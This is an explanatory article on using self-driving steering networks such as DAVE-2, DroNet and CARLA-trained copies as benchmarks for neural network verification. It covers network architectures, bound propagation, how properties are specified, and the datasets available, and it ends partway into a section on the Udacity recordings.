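# Self-driving steering networks as benchmarks for neural network verification

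## What is a steering network, and what does it mean to verify one?

A steering network is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a camera image of the road and outputs one number, the steering command. No separate program looks for lane markings or plans a path. Engineers also call it an end-to-end driving controller. The best-known example is DAVE-2, which NVIDIA presented in 2016 and later renamed PilotNet. Most steering networks in verification research copy its design.

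Verifying a neural network means proving that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set, even when the set has too many inputs to test one by one. Since about 2018, developers of verification programs have used steering networks as test problems, partly because a wrong steering command has a clear physical meaning.

### Learning to steer from a human driver

The training method goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a very small network that steered a vehicle on public roads. In 2003 the American defence research agency DARPA funded a six-month project called DAVE, in which a convolutional network (a type suited to images) drove a 50-centimetre model car around debris. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reports that the car crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings.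 Bojarski and colleagues then built DAVE-2, which applied the same idea to a full-sized car with far more data and computing power.

Researchers call the idea behaviour cloning. A person drives while a computer records the camera images and, for each image, the position of the steering wheel. Kocić, Jovičić and Drndarević (2019), in *An End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Autonomous Driving*, describe the next step in the ordinary terms of machine learning: the images are the features and the steering measurements are the labels. During training, the network computes a command for a recorded image, a program measures the gap between that command and the label, and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. For DAVE-2 the quantity to minimise was the mean squared error,

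(1/M) · Σ (N(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ the steering command that belongs to it, N(xᵢ) the network's output and M the number of images.

NVIDIA's team had recorded about 72 hours of driving by the end of March 2016. They kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in a lane, and sampled those at ten frames a second. They also increased the share of frames showing curves, because a network trained mostly on straight road becomes biased towards driving straight.

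Human drivers seldom wander far from the middle of the lane, so a network trained only to copy them sees hardly any views from a car heading for the verge. A small steering error carries the car towards these unfamiliar views, where the next error is likely to be larger. The team therefore added artificial images. Two extra cameras, to the left and right of the central one, supplied views from shifted positions, and software warped the images to imitate other shifts and rotations. The team labelled each artificial image with a steering command that would return the car to the right position and heading within two seconds. The warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars, poles and trees.

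Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that their first test robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off it, because the training data covered sideways shifts but no misaligned headings. Adding rotated images fixed the problem.

Behaviour cloning fits a function to a finite collection of images, and the training objective does not explicitly limit the function's output for any other image. The 2016 paper ends with a list of unfinished work, including methods for verifying the network's robustness.

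### DAVE-2 layer by layer

The input is a colour image 200 pixels wide and 66 high. NVIDIA splits it into three YUV planes, one for brightness and two for colour, which makes 39,600 numbers. The first layer rescales these numbers by a rule that training does not change.

The next five layers are convolutional, which means that a small grid of weights slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The results form a new image called a feature map. Each layer has dozens of these grids, and each grid produces its own map. In the first three layers the grid is 5 by 5 and moves two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the height and width. In the last two it is 3 by 3 and moves one pixel at a time. After these come three fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 units, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer. The final layer is a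 single output unit.

| Layer | Grid and step | Output (height × width × maps) | Units | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | none | 66 × 200 × 3 | 39,600 | 0 |
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 31 × 98 × 24 | 72,912 | 1,824 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 14 × 47 × 36 | 23,688 | 21,636 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 5 × 22 × 48 | 5,280 | 43,248 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, step 1 | 3 × 20 × 64 | 3,840 | 27,712 |
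| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, step 1 | 1 × 18 × 64 | 1,152 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected 1 | all inputs | 100 | 100 | 115,300 |
| Fully connected 2 | all inputs | 50 | 50 | 5,050 |
| Fully connected 3 | all inputs | 10 | 10 | 510 |
| Output | all inputs | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The grid sizes and steps come from NVIDIA. The number of maps in each of the first three convolutions and the widths of the fully connected layers come from a table of PilotNet's layers in *Autonomous Driving with a Deep Dual-Model Solution for Steering and Braking Control* (2024). The remaining figures are calculated assuming 64 maps in each of the last two convolutions. The resulting totals of 252,219 parameters and 26.9 million connections agree with the figures of about 250 thousand and 27 million given by Bojarski and colleagues. Connections far outnumber parameters because each grid uses the same few weights at hundreds or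 thousands of positions.

Sources count the layers differently. NVIDIA counts nine by including the normalisation layer and leaving out the output unit. *DeepPicar* (Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues, 2017), which rebuilt the network for a toy car, also counts nine, but as five convolutional and four fully connected layers.

The number of units matters more for verification than the number of parameters, because each unit applies a nonlinear function after its weighted sum, and these functions make a proof hard. NVIDIA's paper does not name the function it uses. *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017) describes a similar network of about 265,000 parameters that uses a smooth curve called ELU. Verification researchers usually prefer the simpler ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the network uses ReLU throughout,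 the table gives 107,032 ReLU neurons before the output, in line with the roughly 107,000 that Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher report for a network of this class in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026). About two thirds of these neurons are in the first convolutional layer, which has less than one per cent of the parameters.

### One number, not a class

Earlier driving networks had a separate output for each steering option. According to *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019), ALVINN had 30 output neurons, each standing for one possible steering action. DAVE had two, and *Off road obstacle avoidance through end to end learning* explains that a large value on the first meant left and on the second meant right. DAVE-2 has a single output that can take any value on a continuous scale.

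The scale is 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the turn the car should make. Left turns are negative, right turns are positive, and straight ahead is zero. The scale uses 1/r rather than r because the radius would be infinite on a straight road. In the standard simplified model of a car, 1/r equals the tangent of the front-wheel angle divided by the distance between the axles. For a car with three metres between its axles, a curve of radius 100 metres requires a wheel angle of about 1.7 degrees. Many later steering networks output an angle directly.

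This changes what researchers have to prove. An image classifier outputs a definite label, such as "stop sign", and a researcher can ask whether the label stays the same after a small change to the image. A steering command nearly always shifts a little when the image does, so the researcher has to decide how much movement is acceptable, and the network has no natural threshold. For example, a proof that the command moves by less than 20 degrees could be valid but useless for driving on a motorway.

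By 2020, NVIDIA's PilotNet produced lane boundaries and a whole trajectory for a separate controller to follow, instead of a single steering value. Verification research has mostly kept using the 2016 design.

### Stating a property

A property is a statement of this form, with N for the network and x for its input:

for every x: if x satisfies the input condition, then N(x) satisfies the output condition.

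Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, write the property to be verified as ∀x ∈ ℝⁿ: φₓ(x) ⇒ φᵧ(N(x)), where N is the network and n is the number of input values. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, use programming terms for the two parts, calling the condition on the input the precondition and the condition on the output the postcondition.

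One widely studied kind of property is local robustness. For a steering network it starts from one recorded image x₀, lets every pixel value move by at most some small amount ε, and requires that the steering command move by at most δ:

for every x: if |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j, then |N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ δ.

The set of images that meet the input condition is a pixel ball. Even a tiny one contains too many images to check one by one. If each of DAVE-2's 39,600 input values can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, the ball contains 3^39,600 images, a number with almost 19,000 digits.

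A verifier is a program that takes the trained network and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. It can return three answers. "Proved" means that no input in the set breaks the output condition. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks that condition. "Unknown" means that the verifier stopped without an answer or ran out of time. "Unknown" is common on large networks. For example, when Shriver and colleagues ran Neurify, a leading verifier at the time, on a version of DAVE-2, it took an average of 20,000 seconds per property and returned "unknown".

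A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. A complete verifier can still answer "unknown" if it reaches a time limit, such as one hour, before it decides.

Anyone with a copy of the network can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once. A result of "proved" is harder for an outsider to check because it depends on the verifier being correct. It also applies to only one set of weights, so retraining the network voids it.

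### How proof differs from testing and from statistics

Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and records what happens. NVIDIA tested DAVE-2 this way in simulation and on the road. In a simulator built from recorded video, NVIDIA's team counted an intervention each time the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. The team treated each intervention as six seconds of human driving and defined autonomy as the percentage of time that remained, so ten interventions in 600 seconds would give 90 per cent autonomy. On the road, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time on a typical local drive, excluding lane changes and turns between roads, and drove ten miles of a divided highway without intervention.

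Such figures apply to the conditions of the test and can quickly stop applying when those conditions change. Bojarski and colleagues describe an example from a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017. The team had tuned the car on the demonstration course in unusually rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the organisers moved the fences and banners around the track. Retraining on new recordings fixed both problems. Automated tools such as *DeepTest* (2017) can greatly widen the range of test images, but they still try only a finite number.

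A statistical guarantee goes beyond a list of passed tests by bounding the failure rate. If 3,000 images drawn at random from some source all pass, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand images from that source would fail. The bound holds only for that source, and more tests are needed when failures are rare. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, it would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres to show at the usual 5 per cent significance level that an automated car does better.

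A proof covers every input in the set, so it leaves no failure rate to estimate there, but it applies only to that set. A proof about the pixel ball around one video frame establishes nothing about the next frame, let alone a different road.

### Bound propagation on two pixels

Many current verifiers use bound propagation. They start with the range of each input and calculate ranges layer by layer, ending with a range that contains every possible output. If every value in that range satisfies the output condition, the property holds. A network with two input pixels and two ReLU neurons is small enough to work through by hand.

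Let the first pixel x₁ lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second pixel x₂ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The network is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

steering = 10 (h₁ + h₂) degrees.

The property to prove is that the steering command never exceeds 3.5 degrees.

The simplest form of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value for each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.3. Likewise, x₂ − x₁ lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. The sum h₁ + h₂ is therefore at most 0.4, and the steering command is at most 4 degrees. That bound is correct, but it is above 3.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

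The property is in fact true. Interval arithmetic added the largest h₁ to the largest h₂, but no image produces both, because h₁ is positive only when the first pixel is brighter and h₂ only when the second one is. The true maximum is 3 degrees, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4. The method overestimates it because, after the first step, it no longer tracks that both neurons depend on the same two pixels.

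Branch and bound recovers the lost information by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Here it helps to split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If the difference is zero or positive, h₂ is exactly zero, h₁ is at most 0.3, and the command is at most 3 degrees. If the difference is negative, h₁ is exactly zero, h₂ is at most 0.1, and the command is at most 1 degree. Every image falls into one of these cases and both bounds are below 3.5 degrees, which proves the property.

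A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0.6 and repeating the interval calculation on each part gives a bound of 3 degrees for both, which is again enough. Splitting inputs works well when the input set has only a few dimensions. It is infeasible with 39,600 independent pixel values, so verifiers split on the signs of neurons instead. They only need to split on neurons whose sign the bounds leave undetermined, but each split can double the number of cases, so twenty such neurons can produce about a million cases. This is why the number of ReLU neurons is a common measure of difficulty.

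Random testing can miss a fault in the same network. Suppose the property were "at most 2.9 degrees", which is false. The images that violate it fill a corner of the input square with 1/800 of its area, so a thousand random test images would all pass with a probability of about 29 per cent. Branch and bound computes a bound of 3 degrees in the first case, tests the image at which that bound would occur, and finds a counterexample.

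Plain intervals are the crudest bounds in use. Linear relaxations, the best known being the CROWN family, enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, which lets them track how each neuron depends on the inputs. On the two-pixel network, the upper lines give a maximum of exactly 3 degrees without splitting. The lower lines can give a looser bound than intervals. With one common choice of slopes, they give a minimum of −1 degree, although a sum of two ReLU outputs can never be negative. This looseness builds up across the layers of a deep network, so verifiers combine CROWN with branch and bound, as Ghalan and colleagues do.

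Solver-based methods are exact. They translate the whole network into constraints and use a general-purpose solver to check whether any input in the set breaks the output condition. SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices, such as which side of zero each neuron is on, with a check that the resulting inequalities are consistent. Mixed-integer programming represents each of those choices by a variable that must be 0 or 1, first solves an easier version that allows fractions, and then branches on the variables that came out fractional. Both are complete in principle for ReLU networks, but their completeness makes them slow. The methods that Leofante and colleagues surveyed in 2018 could handle networks with some thousands of nodes. Their example had 1,800 ReLU nodes, and DAVE-2 has about sixty times as many.

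## Why do verification researchers use steering networks as test problems?

DAVE-2 appealed to developers of verifiers partly because it was well beyond what the exact methods of 2018 could handle. They wanted something harder than their usual test problems but not hopelessly large. A steering network also has a simple design and a single output, and anyone can train one on public recordings. Some of these reasons hold up better today than others, and proving a property of a steering network does not prove that a car is safe.

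### Between ACAS Xu and VGG-16

A standard test problem at the time was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right", and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks with a solver of the same name. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units.

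VGG-16, which classifies photographs into 1,000 categories, is at the other end of the scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the competition's test problems.

| Network | Input values | Parameters | ReLU neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (each of 45) | 5 | about 13,000 | 300 | 5 advisory scores |
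| DAVE-2 | 39,600 | about 252,000 | about 107,000 | 1 steering command |
| VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | about 13.6 million | 1,000 class scores |

The figures for ACAS Xu and VGG-16 come from Ladner and colleagues, except VGG-16's neuron count, which follows from the published sizes of its layers.

DAVE-2 has about 19 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and VGG-16 has about 550 times as many as DAVE-2. But DAVE-2 has nearly 8,000 times as many input values as ACAS Xu and about a quarter as many as VGG-16, so unlike ACAS Xu, it tests whether a verifier can handle large inputs.

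ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a verifier can do well on it by splitting them, as the early tool ReluVal did. Its developers report in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) that it struggled on larger networks. Their next tool, Neurify, splits on neurons instead, starting with those that most influence the output. They tried it on a version of DAVE-2 with about half the layers. Shriver and colleagues then chose the full DAVE-2 and DroNet, a drone-steering network of more than 475,000 neurons, because they wanted networks that would test the limits of 2019's tools.

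The difficulty of a verification problem depends on how much the input can change as well as on the size of the network. The competition's VGG-16 properties range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. A single pixel affects only a small patch of each early layer, so most neurons there keep a fixed sign and the verifier has few neurons to split. A researcher can likewise make a steering problem easier or harder by changing the size of the ball of allowed pixel changes.

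### A simple design and public recordings

A verifier can process only the types of layer that its developers have programmed it to handle. According to Shriver and colleagues, CROWN and ReluVal accepted only fully connected layers in 2019. Other tools accepted convolutions but not residual blocks, which add a block's input to the output of its layers. DAVE-2 has only convolutional and fully connected layers, so Neurify could process it unchanged, but Reluplex could run only after Shriver and colleagues had removed all five convolutional layers. DroNet has residual blocks, which the version of the verifier ERAN that they used could not process.

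Simplicity matters less now. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, supports pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks and transformers.

The data are public, but NVIDIA's trained weights are not. Shriver and colleagues used a copy of DAVE-2 that other researchers had trained on recordings from Udacity, an online education company. It takes 100-by-100-pixel images and has 82,669 neurons. Many of the networks called DAVE-2 in the verification literature are copies like this one. They have NVIDIA's arrangement of layers but different weights and often a different input size, so a result about one of them doesn't establish anything about the network that drove NVIDIA's car.

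### One output with a physical meaning

To prove that a classifier keeps its label, a verifier has to show that the correct class still scores higher than every other class, which takes 999 comparisons for VGG-16. For a steering network, the verifier needs only two bounds, the lowest and the highest steering command.

These bounds are useful even when a proof fails. Suppose one verifier shows that the command stays between −4 and 6 degrees, and another shows that it stays between −15 and 20 degrees. Neither has proved that the command stays within 3 degrees of zero, but the first has computed tighter bounds. In 2019 the tools were designed for classifiers, so Shriver and colleagues had to modify ERAN to return the bounds on the output.

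A steering error also translates into a distance on the road. Ghalan and colleagues use the standard simplified model of a car to derive

y = v² T² Δδ / (2L),

where y is the sideways distance, v the speed, T the time for which the error lasts, Δδ the error in the front-wheel angle in radians, and L the distance between the axles. The formula assumes a small, constant error. Their simulated car travels at 8.94 metres per second (20 miles per hour) and has axles 3.005 metres apart. A one-degree error therefore moves it 23 centimetres sideways after one second and 93 centimetres after two. The car has 67 centimetres of room on each side of its lane, so the error would use up that room in about 1.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, the same error would move the car 2.6 metres in one second.

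So a limit in degrees has a physical meaning only for a given speed and duration. Its meaning also depends on whether the angle is that of the steering wheel or the front wheels. The Udacity recordings give the position of the steering wheel, which in many cars turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels. Wang and colleagues allowed the command to differ from the recorded one by up to 30 degrees, which Shriver and colleagues reduced to 10 to make the property more realistic. A 10-degree difference would move Ghalan's car 2.3 metres in one second if measured at the front wheels, but about 15 centimetres if measured at the steering wheel.

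### Test distances and safety standards

Much of this research starts from a concern about rare failures. Wang and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Road testing cannot rule out such failures within a practical distance. The 6.62 billion test kilometres that Ghalan and colleagues cite would take 100 cars about 150 years, driving day and night at 50 kilometres an hour. A weaker claim, that the cars' fatal accident rate is no higher than the motorway's, needs less driving. Showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2 billion kilometres, or 45 years, without a fatal accident. Retraining the network during those years would weaken the evidence, because the cars would have driven the earlier kilometres with different weights.

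Simulation is faster, but it cannot cover every possible input either. An earlier effort to certify ACAS Xu used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for the neural networks because their inputs vary continuously.

Safety standards are another reason. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a working camera faces a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for an entire autonomous product, meaning the structured argument and evidence that it is safe enough.

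Ghalan and colleagues argue that all four are poorly suited to end-to-end networks because they assume that engineers can list the ways a component might fail. For an ordinary component, an engineer can ask what happens if a wire breaks or a sensor sticks, and add a safeguard for each case. The parameters of DAVE-2 have no assigned roles that would allow such a list. Bojarski and colleagues themselves wrote that one cannot cleanly separate the parts of the network that detect road features from the parts that control the steering.

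A proof could supply some of the missing evidence, because it does not require a list of internal faults. Ghalan and colleagues propose using proofs in safety cases, although they note that the car industry has barely begun to do so. The potential to supply this evidence is a good reason to develop verifiers for driving networks, but a much weaker reason to give weight to any single benchmark result. For example, a proof about tiny pixel changes to ten recorded images would not noticeably shorten a road-testing programme.

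### Nobody has specified correct steering

The main weakness of steering networks as test problems is that nobody knows how to specify the right command for an arbitrary image in a form that a verifier can use. ACAS Xu has this problem to a lesser degree. One of its properties requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Another requires "strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left. People can write such requirements because every input is a physical quantity, and they also have the original lookup table as a reference.

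Even these requirements needed correction. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scored advisory when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, and found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which may have been a turn. The requirement had been too strict, and people could see this because each counterexample described an encounter between two aircraft.

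In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted to show that a network from Audi would never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The output condition is a simple inequality, but the input condition is hard to formalize because no practical set of limits on pixel values corresponds to a strong right bend. Two photographs of the same bend, one by day and one by night, can differ in nearly every pixel.

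Leaving out the input condition does not help. When Cheng and colleagues let every pixel take any value, the verifier always produced counterexamples that looked nothing like a road, such as images without texture, and experts rejected them. *Generate and Verify* (2020) argues more generally that most desirable properties of perception networks cannot be formally specified. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls finding the right properties one of the field's hardest problems and the one that researchers discuss least.

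Local robustness became popular partly because researchers can specify it without describing the road. But it only compares the network's outputs on nearby images with its output on the original image. A network that outputs "straight ahead" for every image therefore satisfies every local robustness property, even though it would drive off the road at a bend. Enlarging the pixel ball does not make the property more realistic. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a ball large enough to contain the night-time version of an image also contains images that no camera could produce.

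Shriver and colleagues made one improvement by measuring the deviation from the human driver's recorded command instead of from the network's own output, so a network that steers the wrong way in a bend can fail. However, the recorded command is only what one driver did at one moment. Bojarski and colleagues acknowledged that drivers are not always in the centre of the lane, and marked the lane centre by hand for their simulator. The "straight ahead" network would still pass on every image where the driver steered within 10 degrees of straight.

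Some researchers use a second trained network to specify what they cannot write in logic. Cheng and colleagues trained one to recognise bends, *Generate and Verify* uses one to produce images from a description of the scene, and *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) makes such networks part of the specification itself. The proof then depends on how well the second network works.

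### Current driving systems are much larger

Another objection is that DAVE-2 no longer resembles the systems companies are building. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) says that perception networks in autonomous systems have millions or billions of parameters, and that verification generally works only on networks of modest size. A network with one billion parameters is about 4,000 times the size of DAVE-2.

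Many driving systems now combine several cameras, keep information from earlier frames, use transformers and output a planned trajectory. Additional cameras multiply the number of input values. If a system keeps information from earlier frames, the input condition has to describe a sequence of images instead of a single one. Transformers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so methods that rely on every neuron being a ReLU do not carry over directly. A trajectory has many coordinates, and the output condition has to specify which combinations are acceptable.

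Transformers are still difficult to verify, so the competition's image-classification benchmark for them uses two networks that its designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. These networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, less than a third as many as DAVE-2. A benchmark of image generators contains larger networks, some with transformer layers, but only five of their inputs vary.

### Measuring verifiers instead of cars

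The usual reply is that a benchmark exists to measure progress in verifiers, so it need not be a system anyone would deploy. ACAS Xu supports this view, since the networks that Katz and colleagues verified were early prototypes but have been a common benchmark ever since. In 2017, Reluplex took more than four and a half days in total to prove one property on 41 of them and ran out of time on the other four. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each property on each network.

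A good benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard. If SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier entered in the 2026 competition, can solve nearly all of a benchmark, that benchmark is of little further use for comparing advanced tools. In 2019, the full DAVE-2 was too hard for Neurify, which could decide none of Shriver and colleagues' ten properties on it but proved all ten on a version with five layers removed. Researchers can therefore adjust the difficulty by changing the network as well as the property.

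The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for using steering networks. If a steering network is only a benchmark, a successful proof is evidence about the verifier and not about the safety of any car, so researchers cannot cite road deaths and safety standards to show that the result matters. There is also little reason to prefer steering to any other task with an image as input and one number as output. Progress might not carry over to current driving systems, since a technique that works well on ReLU networks may do little for transformers.

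Ghalan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by verifying the same networks that drive their simulated car. To do this, they keep the networks small, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, and the task simple. The car has one camera and a fixed speed of 20 miles per hour, and the network controls only the steering.

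## Which networks and driving datasets are available?

To verify a steering network, a researcher needs its trained weights and images around which to build the input sets. Most of the networks in published verification work learned to steer either from Udacity's public road recordings or in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

### Copies of DAVE-2

Several of the copies that stand in for NVIDIA's unreleased network come from the researchers who built *DeepXplore* (2017), a testing tool that searches, without hand-made labels, for images on which a network misbehaves. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the same team's study of image transformations, lists three copies: Dave-orig, Dave-norminit and Dave-dropout. All three take colour images of 100 by 100 pixels. As the names suggest, Dave-norminit starts training from differently chosen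 weights, and Dave-dropout randomly switches off units during training.

Shriver and colleagues took their copy from this team. Its layers can be worked out from the neuron counts they give for the full copy and several cut-down versions. The copy has an extra fully connected layer of 1,164 units between the convolutions and the layer of 100 units. If the grids are the same size as NVIDIA's, the copy has about 2.1 million parameters, more than eight times as many as DAVE-2, although it has fewer neurons because its image is smaller. Nearly nine tenths of those parameters connect the last convolutional layer to the extra one.

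Pei and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.091 for Dave-orig, and Shriver and colleagues report 0.008 for their copy. Since 0.091 squared is about 0.008, Pei's figure is probably the root mean squared error, and Shriver's copy is probably Dave-orig. If the angles are in radians, the typical error is about 5 degrees.

The version of DAVE-2 that Wang and colleagues verified with Neurify has 10,276 ReLU neurons, about an eighth as many as Shriver's copy. Its two convolutional layers have 20 × 20 × 24 = 9,600 and 4 × 4 × 36 = 576 neurons, and a fully connected layer has the other 100. The convolutional layers use 5-by-5 grids that move five pixels at a time, so they never overlap.

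Wang and colleagues built their properties into the verifier, which made it hard to run other tools on the same problems. *DNNV* (2021), a framework that gives many verifiers a common interface, repackaged the problems as 200 properties, 50 for each of four kinds of input condition. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) report in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* that DNNV needed old versions of Python and other packages, and that they managed to install only four of its verifiers.

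Udacity also ran a public competition to predict steering angles, and researchers have reused some of the entries. Pei and colleagues included Rambo, one of the top entries, which takes images of 192 by 256 pixels. Other entries appear mainly in testing research. Zhong, Tian and Ray tested two of them, Epoch and Chauffeur, alongside a copy of DAVE-2 in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020). Their images came from Udacity's driving simulator, not its road recordings.

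### DroNet

Loquercio and colleagues published DroNet in 2018, a network that steers a drone along streets. It takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, or 40,000 input values, almost the same number as DAVE-2. The image passes through a convolutional layer and a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Three residual blocks and a fully connected layer follow. DroNet has more than four times as many neurons as DAVE-2.

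It has two outputs, a steering angle and the probability that the drone is about to hit something, so a researcher can state two kinds of property about it. Shriver and colleagues required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the angle for the original image, and the classification (collision or no collision) to stay the same.

The training data combines images from Udacity's central camera, labelled with steering angles, and images from a camera on a bicycle in city streets, labelled for collision. Each image has a label for only one of the two outputs, so a researcher who wants to check both outputs against labels has to use different images for each.

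Shriver and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.021 for the steering angle and 98.3 per cent accuracy for collisions. These figures measure performance on recordings from a car and a bicycle, which do not show the street from the height or angles at which a drone might fly.

### Networks and paired images from CARLA

Ghalan and colleagues released four trained networks in 2026, along with their code and the images they used for verification. Two of the networks steer on a simulated highway and two on an urban arterial road. For each road, one network was trained only on clear conditions, and the other was also trained on fog, night and low sun.

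The two highway networks take colour images of 84 by 28 pixels and have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons. The two arterial networks needed a larger image and have 50,944 and 101,888 neurons, which is consistent with an image of 168 by 56 pixels. All four have three convolutional and two fully connected layers and output the steering angle as a fraction of a 70-degree limit.

Their training labels come from a program that steers towards a point ahead on a known route. This program can compute a command for any position of the car, including positions outside the lane that a human driver would avoid. When a network steered the car off course during training, the program computed the correct recovery command, and the team added that example to the training data.

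The simulator renders a pair of images at each chosen position on the route, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The arterial has 133 such positions, roughly 14 metres apart. The camera does not move between the two images, so they differ only because of the changed condition.

Real recordings can hardly provide pairs of images that differ only in the weather. Ghalan and colleagues considered ACDC, a collection of photographs that pairs each scene in bad conditions with a view of the same place in clear conditions. They rejected it because the paired photographs come from separate drives and also differ in viewpoint and other details. Even in the CARLA simulator, they could repeat a drive exactly only after fixing the time step, making each steering command take effect at the intended step, and turning off the gradual loading of surface textures.

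### A toy car and a catalogue

Bukhari and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale, with a robot car on a road made of LEGO plates. They published 385 photographs from its camera. Their network outputs the coordinates of the track's centre in the image, and other software turns these into motor commands. It is not strictly a steering network, but it is a useful comparison because it also turns an image into continuous numbers. Its max-pooling layers and smooth final tanh function ruled out several of the verifiers the team tried.

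The table lists the networks that verification researchers have used, with DAVE-2 for comparison. All of them use a camera as their only sensor. The weights column gives the latest published sign that a trained network was available, since a link that worked in 2019 may no longer work. Image sizes are width by height, except for Rambo, which follows the order Pei and colleagues use.

| Network | Image | Output | Size | Training data | Trained weights | Verification work |
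|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 (2016) | 200 × 66, colour | 1/r, per metre | about 107,000 neurons, 252,000 parameters | NVIDIA's recordings | not released | copies only |
| Rambo (Udacity entry) | 192 × 256 | steering-wheel angle | not stated | Udacity | in use in 2017 | Pei and colleagues |
| Dave-orig and two variants (2017) | 100 × 100, colour | steering-wheel angle | 82,669 neurons in Shriver's copy | Udacity | in use by a second team in 2019 | Pei and colleagues; Shriver and colleagues |
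| Small DAVE (2018) | 100 × 100, colour | steering-wheel angle | 10,276 ReLU neurons | Udacity | in a benchmark repackaged in 2021 | Wang and colleagues; *DNNV* |
| DroNet (2018) | 200 × 200, grey | steering angle; collision probability | over 475,000 neurons | Udacity and bicycle images | in use in 2019 | Shriver and colleagues |
| LEGO-road network (2024) | 112 × 112, grey | track-centre coordinates | 234,136 parameters | 385 photographs | photographs released in 2024 | Bukhari and colleagues |
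| Two highway networks (2026) | 84 × 28, colour | fraction of 70 degrees | 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons | CARLA | released in 2026 | Ghalan and colleagues |
| Two arterial networks (2026) | probably 168 × 56, colour | fraction of 70 degrees | 50,944 and 101,888 ReLU neurons | CARLA | released in 2026 | Ghalan and colleagues |

Anyone starting now would probably do best with the CARLA networks, because their release includes the weights, the code and the exact images. The small DAVE is the natural choice for comparison with older results.

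### The Udacity recordings

According to Shriver and colleagues, Udacity's training set contains 101,396 images from three cameras behind the windscreen, facing left, centre and right. At three images per moment, the set covers about 33,800 moments. Each image comes with the position of the steering wheel at that moment.

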